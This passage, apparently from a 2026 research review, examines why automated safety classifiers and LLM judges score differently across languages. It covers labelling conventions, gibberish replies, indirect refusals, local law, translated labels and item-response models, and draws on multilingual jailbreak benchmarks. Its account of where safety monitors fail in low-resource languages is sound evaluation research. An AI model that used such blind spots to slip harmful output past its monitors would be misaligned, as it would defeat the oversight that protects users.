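Arabic is 4 points behind English in strict mode and 31 points behind in loose mode. Spanish is behind English in one mode and ahead in the other. If the Arabic prompts are faithful translations, they should be about as disputable as the English ones, so the larger drop in Arabic suggests that the classifier's predictions are less confident in Arabic. Arabic annotators may also have labelled more mild insults as harmful. F1 scores alone aren't enough to separate these two explanations.

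Results within English give clearer evidence that labelling conventions matter. On Aegis, Qwen3Guard-8B scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The classifier and the language are the same, so the reversal must come from the texts and the annotators' rules. The Qwen Team's headline averages use whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. A developer entering a new language can't pick the better mode until they know which convention applies.

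Strict mode isn't a safe default either. On RTP-LX it flags about 29% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3% in loose mode, but this hardly affects F1 because so few of the prompts are harmless. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested the smallest Qwen3Guard on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. The model labelled 40% to 50% of them "unsafe" in ten of the eleven languages. With "controversial" verdicts included, the range was 78% to 85%.

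The mode matters much less for replies than for prompts. The Qwen Team suggests that the makers of test sets disagree about prompts in particular. Some let a borderline prompt through, trusting the model to answer it safely, while others want it blocked before the model sees it. GPT-5.1's results fit this explanation. In Bai and colleagues' tests, it flagged only 45% of the harmful RTP-LX prompts but 93% of the harmful replies, so its main problem with the prompts is unlikely to be that it can't read the languages.

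### Replies that make no sense

Models often write nonsense in their weaker languages, and researchers treat it in different ways. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 grade Llama 3 8B's replies to MultiJail as safe, unsafe or invalid. A reply was invalid if it was not in natural sentences, had nothing to do with the request or showed that the model had not understood it.

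The table gives the judges' counts and the rate of unsafe replies under three possible rules for invalid ones:

| Language and judge | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid | Unsafe rate, invalid as safe | Invalid left out | Invalid as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, GPT-4o | 88 | 129 | 94 | 41.5% | 59.4% | 71.7% |
| Swahili, Claude | 111 | 133 | 71 | 42.2% | 54.5% | 64.8% |
| Javanese, GPT-4o | 163 | 33 | 139 | 9.9% | 16.8% | 51.3% |
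| Javanese, Claude | 178 | 46 | 111 | 13.7% | 20.5% | 46.9% |
| Italian, GPT-4o | 257 | 52 | 6 | 16.5% | 16.8% | 18.4% |
| Italian, Claude | 257 | 56 | 2 | 17.8% | 17.9% | 18.4% |

The Javanese counts add up to 335 for both judges, although MultiJail has only 315 prompts per language, so the Javanese rates are approximate.

Zhang and colleagues divide the number of unsafe replies by the number of prompts, which in effect counts invalid replies as safe. Under that rule, with GPT-4o's labels, the model looks safer in Javanese than in Italian. Leaving out invalid replies makes the two languages' unsafe rates about the same, and counting them as unsafe makes the Javanese rate almost three times the Italian one. Changing how invalid replies are counted can shift the Swahili and Javanese rates by 23 to 41 points, while switching judges shifts them by at most 7.

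The rule also affects an auditor's score. A safety classifier that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" might agree with GPT-4o on every Swahili reply that makes sense and label all the nonsense safe. If the annotators had labelled the nonsense unsafe, the classifier would catch 129 of 223 unsafe replies, a recall of 58%. If they had left it out, recall would be 100%. GPT-4o found no invalid replies in English, so the choice of rule would create a gap between the two languages even if the classifier never misread a reply.

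Other researchers handle nonsense replies differently. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores a MultiJail reply 1 if it fulfils the harmful request and 0 if the model refuses, which leaves no obvious place for gibberish. In the joint testing exercise, an acceptable reply had to be relevant as well as safe, and Vij and colleagues introduced an "N.A." label partway through for cases that fitted neither category. Even so, some French replies passed only because the model had misunderstood the prompt. One prompt told the model to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed Moon landing. The model decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, so its reply didn't break the rule.

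None of the three rules is right for every purpose. Gibberish doesn't help a criminal, so counting it as safe makes sense for estimating how much harmful help users receive, but less sense for judging whether a model's safeguards work. Zhang and colleagues found that 87% of Qwen3-8B's Swahili replies were invalid before they fine-tuned it on another model's refusals. After fine-tuning, the invalid share fell by about ten points and the unsafe share rose by about as much. The model became more dangerous in Swahili, but its unsafe rate had been low before mostly because it could barely answer.

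It isn't clear which judge's "invalid" labels are better. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people on 300 replies from their fine-tuned models, but they report only the totals of safe and unsafe replies. People labelled 136 replies unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150. Opposite mistakes cancel out in the totals, so the two may have disagreed on many more than 14 replies.

### Refusals that never say no

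Vij and colleagues report that models tend to avoid flat refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, whose speakers may find them impolite. English refusals often opened with "I cannot", while Farsi ones opened with an explanation and often contained no explicit refusal. When someone asked about creating malware, one model's English reply stressed that this was unethical, but its Farsi reply offered general information about developing software and never mentioned malware.

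An annotator who checks whether the user got what they wanted would count the Farsi reply as a refusal, but one who looks for a statement of refusal would not. The two could therefore produce different refusal rates for the same model, even if both understood every word.

In a harder French case, a user asked how some people escape the consequences of tax fraud. The model called tax fraud a serious crime, then explained that those who seem to get away with it may be lucky, have expensive lawyers or use tax havens. The French team presents this as a refusal because the information is general and harmless, but a stricter annotator might call it an answer with a warning.

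The Korean case is weaker evidence of a difference in refusals. The user asked whether it was unfair that only big companies benefit from trademark protection. In English, the model corrected the premise, and in Korean it sympathised and suggested legal aid for small creators. The replies differ in tone, but the user had only asked for an opinion, and the model didn't refuse in either language.

In Japanese, the judge missed enough refusals to lower the measured refusal rate from 47% to 27%. The judge and the annotators considered all of these replies acceptable, so the disagreement doesn't affect the safety verdict. Japanese politeness can't fully explain the missed refusals, because many of the replies were in English.

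Some disagreements about refusals are plain errors that politeness conventions can't explain. One Swahili reply began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the judge recorded no refusal.

Indirectness can also make it hard to judge how safe a reply is. When a user argued for denying girls an education, a model's English reply strongly condemned the idea. Its Farsi reply said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only subtly. The Farsi annotator accepted this reply under the exercise's guidelines but worried that it could reinforce the user's belief. More Farsi speakers could help to establish whether readers would notice the disagreement, but how firmly a chatbot should object is a question of values.

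### Local law

The same request can be harmful in one place and harmless in another because laws differ. The Canadian team's Cantonese test included a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, meant to test whether a model would help with copyright infringement. The team had translated the prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies by the laws and customs facing Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Copying the poem was legal there because Eliot died in 1965 and his Canadian copyright expired at the start of 2016.

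In Britain, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so a Cantonese speaker in London who made the same request could be asking for help with an infringement. The language alone therefore doesn't determine the correct label. The date Eliot's copyright expires in a given country is a matter of fact, but somebody has to decide which country's law the audit should apply.

An auditor could take the applicable rule as input, as Bai and colleagues designed SingGuard to do. They tested it on 2,000 examples that pair content with a set of rules, some of which reverse the usual verdict. In its slow mode, which reasons through the rules one at a time, SingGuard was right on 57% of examples where a new rule banned content that is normally allowed. It was right on 72% of examples where the rules allowed content that is normally banned, as in the Eliot case. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose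 model, scored 38% and 74% on the same two groups. Training helped the model enforce new bans but not drop old ones. The results aren't broken down by language, so they don't show how well SingGuard would follow a rule when judging Cantonese text.

People can also reach different verdicts under the same written rule. One prompt in the joint exercise asked how a rogue agent in a digital war might disable copyright enforcement. The English and French replies had similar content, but only the French annotator thought the details were specific enough to act on. Only one annotator judged the reply in each language, so the disagreement could easily reflect the two individuals rather than their countries.

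A difference in a judge's verdicts between languages does not always reflect a local standard. One model, asked for a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition, named the hero Caleb in English and gave him an Afghan name in Farsi. The plots were much the same, but the judge gave the two stories opposite verdicts. The Canadian team treats this as bias in the judge, and nothing in the example suggests a law or custom that would justify the different verdicts.

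### Labels copied from English

When researchers translate a test set, they usually copy its labels. A copied label can be wrong because the translation changed the meaning, as when a Malay prompt used the word for "copy" instead of "forge". Even if the translation is accurate, the label can be wrong because readers of the two languages interpret the same statement differently.

Bai and colleagues filtered SingGuard's translated training data for the first problem, much as the NVIDIA team did. This filter would also discard accurate translations whose force really had changed, which are the examples that could teach a classifier where conventions differ.

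The risk is probably greatest for harm that depends on context. In the work behind RTP-LX, cited by Sabadin and colleagues, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) tested language models as judges in 28 languages and found that they had difficulty with subtle content such as microaggressions and bias. Whether a remark is a microaggression can depend on who says it to whom, and on stereotypes that exist in one country but not another. Labels copied from English may therefore be least reliable for the content that models already have the most difficulty judging.

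Translated tests can also make an auditor look better than it is. Sabadin and colleagues point to Aakanksha and colleagues (2024), who collected red-teaming prompts, written to provoke harmful replies, in several languages and separated globally recognised harms from those specific to a local context. A test translated from English is likely to contain few of the local harms, so an auditor could miss all of them and still score well.

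Classifiers may have a similar problem in Arabic. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) argues that Arabic speakers may refer to mental health, religion or honour indirectly or by euphemism. A classifier trained on translated English could then miss harmful requests and flag harmless ones.

### One standard or several

The case for a single standard is strongest for the gravest harms. Probably no culture would accept a chatbot giving instructions for a nerve agent. Abdelnasser and colleagues apply the same 12 hazard categories, from a list by the industry group MLCommons, to standard Arabic and five regional varieties. They treat the kinds of harm as the same across all six, with only the wording varying. Kumar and colleagues' bilingual workers gave closely matching labels to English texts and their translations, which offers some support for this approach.

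But the same workers read both versions, so the result shows that translation preserved the harm for them, not that Thai and Swedish speakers share a standard. To test that, separate groups of native speakers would need to label the same requests. Labels for some of the 12 categories, such as defamation, intellectual property and unqualified legal advice, also depend partly on local law, whereas instructions for chemical weapons are dangerous anywhere.

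One argument against a single standard is that it misjudges some speakers, even within English. Sabadin and colleagues cite Sap and colleagues (2019), who found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect, so some of the labels given without that information were probably mistakes about meaning. A later study by Sap and colleagues (2022) found that annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Information about dialect might not change those labels, because the annotators' values differ.

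Sabadin and colleagues take a position between the two, arguing that harmful acts, such as persuading a child to keep a secret or pressing someone for money, occur in every language, though the wording varies. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming from an unknown adult but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise. On this view, a label should depend on what a message does, and annotators in every language could share that standard.

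The idea is plausible but largely untested. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams in any language. They also concede that judging who is speaking, and why, is partly cultural. All three authors work for or advise Tuteliq, which sells detection of harmful behaviour, and they declare this interest.

Their experiment on hate speech shows how much label reliability can vary between languages. Native speakers had labelled implicit hate, which contains no slurs or explicit insults, and harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. The table compares typical annotators with two classifiers on these cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful cases and the share of harmless cases that an annotator got right. For yes/no verdicts, it equals AUROC.

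| Language | Annotators, balanced accuracy | Qwen3Guard-8B, AUROC | PolyGuard-Qwen, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

French annotators called 55% of the sentences officially labelled harmless hateful. Their balanced accuracy of 0.70 implies that they recognised about 95% of the implicit hate, so nearly all their disagreement with the official labels was over the sentences labelled harmless. A classifier that agreed with them would score badly against the official labels. The English figure is high partly because the English set had been filtered to keep only cases on which most annotators agreed with the official label.

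Disputed labels can't explain why both classifiers did little better than guessing in Arabic, because Arabic speakers mostly agreed with the official labels. The developers built these classifiers to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, but the same mismatch applies in English and French, where the classifiers did far better.

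## Telling a representation gap from a labelling gap

Suppose an auditor's F1 is 85 on English replies and 60 on Amharic ones. It is natural to infer that the auditor represents Amharic worse, meaning that its activations hold less information about which Amharic replies are harmful. That may be true, but at least five other explanations would fit the same two numbers:

| Explanation | What differs in Amharic | Test |
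|---|---|---|
| Worse representation | The auditor has less information about harm | Add harmless examples worded like harmful ones |
| Shifted threshold | Scores are higher or lower overall | Reset the threshold on a few local examples |
| Poor read-out | The auditor encodes the right verdict but doesn't output it | Compare a probe on its activations with its verdict |
| Bad translation | The text no longer means what the English did | Translate it back |
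| Different labels | Annotators apply another rule | Have several native speakers relabel the same items blind |
| Different replies | The audited model writes other things | Give the auditor the same replies in both languages |

### How different labels imitate different scores

Different labels are especially hard to spot because they can look like a problem with the auditor's scores. Take an invented auditor that flags any reply scoring above 5. It gives eight replies exactly the same scores in English and in a second language, but speakers of that language disagree with the English labels on two of them:

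| Labels | Harmful replies score | Harmless replies score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Local, accepting the 6 and 7 | 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 1.0 | 50% | 100% |
| Local, accepting the 8 and 9 | 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 9 | 0.67 | 50% | 100% |
| Local, rejecting the 3 and 4 | 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2 | 1.0 | 100% | 67% |

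If local annotators accept the replies that scored 6 and 7, the result looks like miscalibration, because the scores still separate accepted from rejected replies perfectly and raising the threshold to 7.5 restores full precision. If the annotators instead reject the replies that scored 3 and 4, the result looks like miscalibration in the other direction.

If they accept the 8 and 9 instead, the result looks like lost separation, and no threshold fixes it. This could happen with strong insults that friends use affectionately. The auditor needs examples with local labels rather than more training text in the language, because it already reads these replies as well as it reads the English ones.

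Experts can disagree with a dataset's labels often enough to distort an auditor's measured error rates. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, generated harmful prompts and harmless counterparts in 60 languages, then collected 600 judgements in 11 languages from safety experts who were native or fluent speakers. The experts endorsed 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. An auditor that always agreed with the experts would appear to miss 9% of the prompts labelled harmful and raise false alarms on 35% of those labelled harmless. Some of the disputed prompts were probably faulty, since a softened or fictional version of a request could still read as harmful. Others were harmful only in certain contexts, so the expert's judgement depended on how they applied the rubric.

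### Testing the auditor

A test for a representation gap needs hard negatives, meaning harmless cases worded much like the harmful ones, because Balani and Panda's probes did well on easy negatives even in Amharic. If an auditor can still separate the harmful cases from hard negatives, a serious representation gap is unlikely.

Failure is harder to interpret. Matched examples often differ by only a word or two, so a small translation error can erase the difference and may leave the copied label wrong. Training a second probe on matched Amharic examples would show whether the English-trained probe had missed something, but this test would still depend on correct translations and labels.

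Resetting the threshold shows whether the scores still separate harmful from harmless cases. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) shows how far scores can shift while the order of replies barely changes. It tested four LLM judges and four reward models, which score replies to train other models, on the same professionally translated replies in 23 languages. The eight models usually picked the better of two replies over 90% of the time, but under a single threshold, acceptance rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points.

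On safety questions, one reward model chose the better reply 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it accepted 23% of the English replies and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For a question about why free speech leads to hate speech, a reply that wrongly treated the premise as true scored −4.51 in English, below the acceptance threshold, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it. In general, the evaluators were more lenient in languages with less data.

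Choosing the better of two replies to one question is easier than separating good from bad replies across many questions, so new thresholds might not remove all of these errors. To use them, the auditor must also know which language a prompt is in. When Zhou, Resck and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English wrapper, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts English. With thresholds chosen using its labels, the acceptance rate was 75% instead of the intended 50%.

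A successful reset also can't show whether the scores or the labels changed. In the invented example, raising the threshold to 7.5 works perfectly although every score is unchanged. Comparing the raw scores of each reply and its translation avoids this problem because it needs no labels. If the scores match, the threshold needs to change because of the labels. If they differ, either the auditor treats the languages differently or the translation has changed the reply.

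Comparing a probe with the auditor's own verdict tests for poor read-out, where the auditor encodes something but fails to output it. If the probe's advantage over the verdict is larger in Arabic than in English, the auditor may have this problem in Arabic, as Ahmad and colleagues found with factual claims. With harm, the larger advantage could also arise because a probe trained on Arabic speakers' labels learns their rule, while an LLM judge follows its rubric. The probe would then do better even if the judge's read-out were perfect. Training and scoring the probe on each set of labels in turn would help to rule this out.

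Aziz and colleagues compared a direction in the activations with whether the model refused. Refusals are a poor substitute in this test for the model's verdict on whether a request is harmful, because a model can recognise the harm and still comply. Asking the same model for that verdict would give a closer comparison.

### Testing the text and the labels

An auditor may face a harder test in one language because the audited model writes differently in it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, studied harmful requests to models that can fetch web pages. They used another model to classify non-harmful replies by four small models told to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model either cited language difficulties or failed to give a usable answer. Replies like these could lower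 an auditor's score even if the auditor read Hindi as well as English.

Holding the replies fixed removes this explanation. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) separately varies the languages of the question, the answer and the checking prompt in a task where a model estimates the probability that an answer is correct. When only the checking prompt's language changes, the answers and labels stay the same, so neither can explain a change in the estimates. A safety auditor could be tested the same way by translating only its rubric.

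To test how well an auditor reads different languages, researchers have to translate the replies, which can introduce errors. Translating them back into English catches some of these errors. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), the back-translations had average similarities to the originals of 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1. Even so, of the prompts that a judge labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% harmless after translation. The judge also disagreed with the dataset's labels on 11.3% of the English prompts, so many of the changed labels could be its own mistakes. According to the study, only human labels could separate the judge's errors from the translator's.

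Back-translation can also miss a change in how strong a word is, for example if a mild Tajik word is translated back into the stronger English original. Ivanova accepts that neither automatic measures nor her own checks can guarantee that a translated prompt is as harmful to speakers of the target language as the original is to English speakers.

The Igbo results in Nawal and colleagues' study show how hard it is to tell an auditor's error from a translator's. GPT-4o judged 163 replies in Igbo and again in English translation. It changed its verdict on 45 of them, 31 from safe to harmful and 14 from harmful to safe. It may have missed harm when reading Igbo, or the translations may have made some replies sound worse. No Igbo speaker labelled the replies, and a second translation system didn't resolve the question, because on a smaller sample the verdicts on the original and the two translations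 all matched only 60.3% of the time.

Researchers who check only the translations can mistake an auditor's errors for the audited model's. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small version of Llama Guard 3 labelled none of Llama 3.1's 75 English replies unsafe, but 35 of its 375 replies in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Keeping only prompts on which two translators broadly agreed changed the rates by at most 2.4 percentage points. The paper states that it has no matching check on the classifier. The results would be about the same if every reply were harmless and Llama Guard wrongly flagged 9% of those outside English and none in English.

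Relabelling tests the labels directly. Several native speakers label the same items under one written rubric, without seeing the old labels, the auditor's verdicts or the English versions. The old labels are hidden because they can influence the new ones. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to users' factual errors, a lead annotator labelled English translations, and native speakers then corrected those labels using the original text. Both German annotators disagreed that words such as *praxisnah* ("practical") were praise. They might have disagreed with more of the lead annotator's labels if they had not seen them first.

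One annotator per language isn't enough to tell a representation gap from a labelling gap. In Nawal and colleagues' study, one native speaker per language labelled 400 replies without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4o gave the same grade as the annotator, on a five-point scale, in 85% of cases in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. The lower figure for Hindi could mean that GPT-4o is weaker in Hindi or that the Hindi annotator was unusually strict. With several annotators per language, researchers can measure how much people disagree within a language before comparing languages.

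Even several annotators per language may not be enough if the Hindi speakers label only Hindi and the English speakers label only English, because stricter annotators would then be indistinguishable from a stricter labelling convention. Bilingual annotators can connect the two groups by labelling some items in both languages, preferably weeks apart so that they don't repeat their first labels from memory.

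### Estimating several causes at once

Each of these tests isolates one cause, but a statistical model can estimate several together if many models have answered the same prompts. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* does this for audited models with item response theory, a method developed for exams. In an exam, a student's chance of answering correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe reply is a correct answer. The probability that model j replies safely to prompt i in language L is:

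P(safe) = σ(αᵢ [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θⱼ | How safe model j is in general |
| δⱼL | How much safer model j is in language L than in English (negative if less safe) |
| βᵢ | How hard prompt i is to answer safely in English |
| γL | How much harder every prompt becomes in language L |
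| τᵢL | How much harder prompt i becomes in language L beyond that |
| αᵢ | How sharply prompt i distinguishes safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all 0. In an invented example, a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has α = 1 and β = 0.5, so the chance of a safe reply in English is σ(1.5), or 82%. If γ is 0.3 and δ is 0 in Thai, the chance falls to 77%. If the prompt also has a τ of 1.2, the chance falls to 50%. A count of unsafe replies would show only the total drop.

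The data alone can't separate some of these quantities. Raising γ for Thai and lowering every Thai τ by the same amount leaves all the predictions unchanged. To fix the scale, the researchers chose 40 anchor prompts whose behaviour seemed to change least between languages and kept their τ close to 0. They also assumed that most other τ are small. The same problem affects γ and δ. If every model is less safe in Swahili, the data alone can't show whether the models are weaker in Swahili or the prompts are harder.

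The researchers tested 61 configurations of 16 models, with most models at four randomness settings. Each configuration answered 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, producing about 1.9 million replies. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but severe mistranslations accounted for some of the most extreme values. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated the translations, and six of the prompts with the 50 largest gaps were badly mistranslated, compared with about two expected by chance.

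The Bengali translation changed a question about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up. Its τ was 8.2, one of the largest in the study. The judge labelled more than half the replies unsafe, even though the translation had made the request more innocent. The models may have inferred the original meaning from the rest of the question, which mentioned avoiding the alarm, or the judge may have marked harmless replies as unsafe.

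Cultural differences may explain some of the other large gaps. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with extreme values of τ and perfect translations, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Five of those 12 came across differently, for example as less threatening or less specific. If a request is less threatening to a Thai reader, a helpful answer may be acceptable in Thai, and the "unsafe" label may reflect an English convention. τ could therefore be partly measuring a labelling gap.

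The 22 configurations that were least safe in English are all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. With each of the other languages as the reference, the count stayed between 19 and 22. The 22 are not independent, because the Grok configurations come from only four models. But the pattern also holds for six of the 16 models when each is tested at one setting.

One judge, GPT-5.2, produced all the labels for the main analysis. If it were more lenient in Bengali, the statistical model would attribute the difference to Bengali prompts or to the audited models, because the formula has no term for the judge. In a comparison of three judges, disagreement was only weakly related to the size of τ overall. But for the 100 largest gaps, the judges disagreed 17.7% of the time, versus 9.8% for the rest. Judge error may therefore matter most for the prompts that researchers are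 most likely to examine.

The formula also assumes that αᵢ is the same in every language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, using translated maths and general-knowledge questions and about 100 models, and fitting each language separately. Between languages, the questions' difficulty rankings had an average correlation of about 0.5, but the correlation for how sharply the questions distinguished models (α) was only about 0.1. If safety prompts behave similarly, some of the estimated τ could come from using the same αᵢ for all ten languages.

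### Putting auditors in the place of models

The same formula could apply to auditors. Each auditor would be a test-taker, each reply a question, and each verdict that matches the reference label a correct answer. A large negative δ for one auditor in Telugu would suggest a problem with that auditor. A large τ for one Telugu reply would mean that auditors in general misjudged it, which would suggest a fault in its translation or label. It wouldn't prove one, because auditors trained on similar English data may make the same mistakes.

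Researchers could then fit the model twice, once with labels copied from English and once with labels from native speakers. If a gap disappears with the native speakers' labels, it was a labelling gap. If it remains, the auditor or the translation is the more likely cause.

Marking verdicts only as right or wrong would hide shifts in the threshold, however, because a lenient auditor does well on harmless replies and badly on harmful ones. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version of the method designed for raters. Nine language models rated comments for signs of hate speech, and the formula for each step up the rating scale is:

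log-odds of the higher rating = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for that step

A rater with a higher severity needs more evidence before choosing the higher rating. All nine models had a lower severity than the median human rater, so they flagged comments more readily. Sachdeva and Boudol also added a term for how each model's severity changes with the group that a comment targets. Replacing the group with the language would directly estimate how each auditor's threshold shifts between languages. Sachdeva and Boudol couldn't estimate this because the comments they used are largely in English.

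This formula assumes that all raters distinguish hateful from harmless comments equally sharply. To detect an auditor that distinguishes them less sharply in some languages, it would need another term for each auditor's sharpness in each language. The human ratings would also need their own scale, so that averaging doesn't hide a difference between people and auditors. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this for summaries by fitting separate models to the human and LLM raters.

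The data would have to include harmful and harmless replies in every language, with every auditor judging every reply. Some replies would have to serve as anchors, which means that speakers of all the languages agree on what they mean and how to label them. Twenty auditors judging 300 replies in each of ten languages would produce 60,000 verdicts, and running them would cost little. Three native speakers would also have to label each reply, for a total of 9,000 labels, 15 times as many as the two evaluators produced to check GPT-5.2. Twenty auditors might still be too few for precise estimates, and testing one auditor at several settings would add less information than testing different auditors.

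### The missing crossed experiment

The most direct experiment would give the same replies to several auditors in several languages and score their verdicts against both native and inherited labels. No study published by early December 2026 appears to do all of this, but several contain parts of it:

| Study | Same texts across languages | Several auditors | Native speakers' labels | Labels inherited from English |
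|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | yes, six languages | six judges | no | no |
| Zhou, Resck and colleagues | yes, 23 languages | eight judges and reward models | no | yes |
| Kumar and colleagues | yes, each translation beside the English | not scored against the native labels | three people per item, 50 items per language | yes |
| Khan and colleagues | no, each reply written in its own language | three judges | yes | no |
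| Nawal and colleagues | each reply in the original and in English | three judges | one person each for English, Chinese and Hindi | no |

Nawal and colleagues come closest to testing an auditor and a translator together. But they translated replies from Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, while their human labels are for replies in English, Chinese and Hindi, so no reply has both a native speaker's label and verdicts from before and after translation.

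The easiest way to tell the two gaps apart might be to complete Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiment. They already have the translations and the judges' verdicts, and they chose the languages partly because native speakers were available. Labelling each version of the 356 replies three times would take about 6,400 labels, and copying the English labels to the translations would provide the inherited set. Safety classifiers could then label the same texts at little cost. The researchers would also need to add more harmful replies, since most of the current ones are advice that nearly all the judges considered safe.

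## What an audit in many languages would need

An experiment like that would show why an auditor does worse in one language than another. For a developer about to release a model, the more practical question is how often the model misbehaves in each language its users speak. To answer it with an automated auditor, the developer must know how often the auditor is wrong in each language. Few published tests report those error rates.

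### Which languages the tests cover

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Tests for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and from advanced cyberattacks are especially concentrated in English. AILuminate, a public benchmark from MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of harm in English, French and Chinese, with five more Asian languages planned. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognise the need for evaluations in under-represented languages.

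The same few languages recur in research. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 studies whose datasets covered 111 languages, most often Chinese, French and Italian. About 85% of the datasets included an Indo-European language, while fewer than 11% included a Dravidian one such as Telugu. Joshi, Santy and colleagues group languages into six classes by how well resourced they are; 90% of the datasets included a language from the best-resourced class and 8% included one from the least-resourced.

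The imbalance has eased slightly in relative terms, although the absolute gap has grown. Yong and colleagues found that 1 of 7 safety papers went beyond English in 2020, and 35 of 153 did in 2024.

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 27 safety benchmarks and 10 tests of general ability. Nine of the 10 ability tests focus on low-resource languages, but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks do. There are evidently people who can write and check test material in these languages, so a shortage of speakers can't fully explain why so few safety benchmarks focus on them.

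Tests of judges cover an even narrower range of languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* surveys 33 papers, of which 19 include a low-resource language. In eight of those, low-resource languages make up at least half of the languages covered. Six of the eight focus on South Asia, and the other two are about Yoruba and Romanian. None of the 33 papers covers an Indigenous American or Pacific language.

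In 23 of the 33 papers, researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels, but not always in the languages where they used it. One team built a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers report no comparison with labels, and in three of these the judge assessed text in low-resource languages.

### What a developer's own report shows

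Yong and colleagues also looked at 24 top-ranking chatbot models with published system reports. Twenty of them supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, shows how much a reader can learn from such a report. It dates from September, and Anthropic announced the next versions in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic tested the model on harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, all of which belong to the top two of Joshi, Santy and colleagues' classes. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless replies to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones.

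Both figures pool the seven languages, which could hide a large difference between them. If each language contributed equally and the rate was 96% in six of them, it would be about 87% in the seventh, and harmful replies would be more than three times as common in that language as in each of the others.

A difference between languages can't be hidden in the refusal figure in this way, because a pooled rate of zero means the grader recorded no refusals in any language. The figure could still be wrong if the grader overlooks refusals in one language, as the judge in the joint testing exercise did in Farsi. Anthropic describes its grading of harmful requests as deliberately conservative. For example, the grader flagged replies that discouraged drug use but gave procedural detail. The account of these tests includes no accuracy figures for the grader in any language, although it refers readers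 to an earlier card for most of the method.

Anthropic ran these tests without the probes and other safeguards it adds in production. The results therefore apply only to the model, not to the auditors that would monitor it in Hindi or Korean. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because it is unclear how much of the weaker safety outside English comes from models and how much from the classifiers around them.

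### How auditor error distorts a comparison

An auditor's errors can reverse the order of two languages. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that the auditor doesn't flag. If the true rate of harmful replies is p, then:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the harmful replies that the auditor catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives the true rate:

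true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

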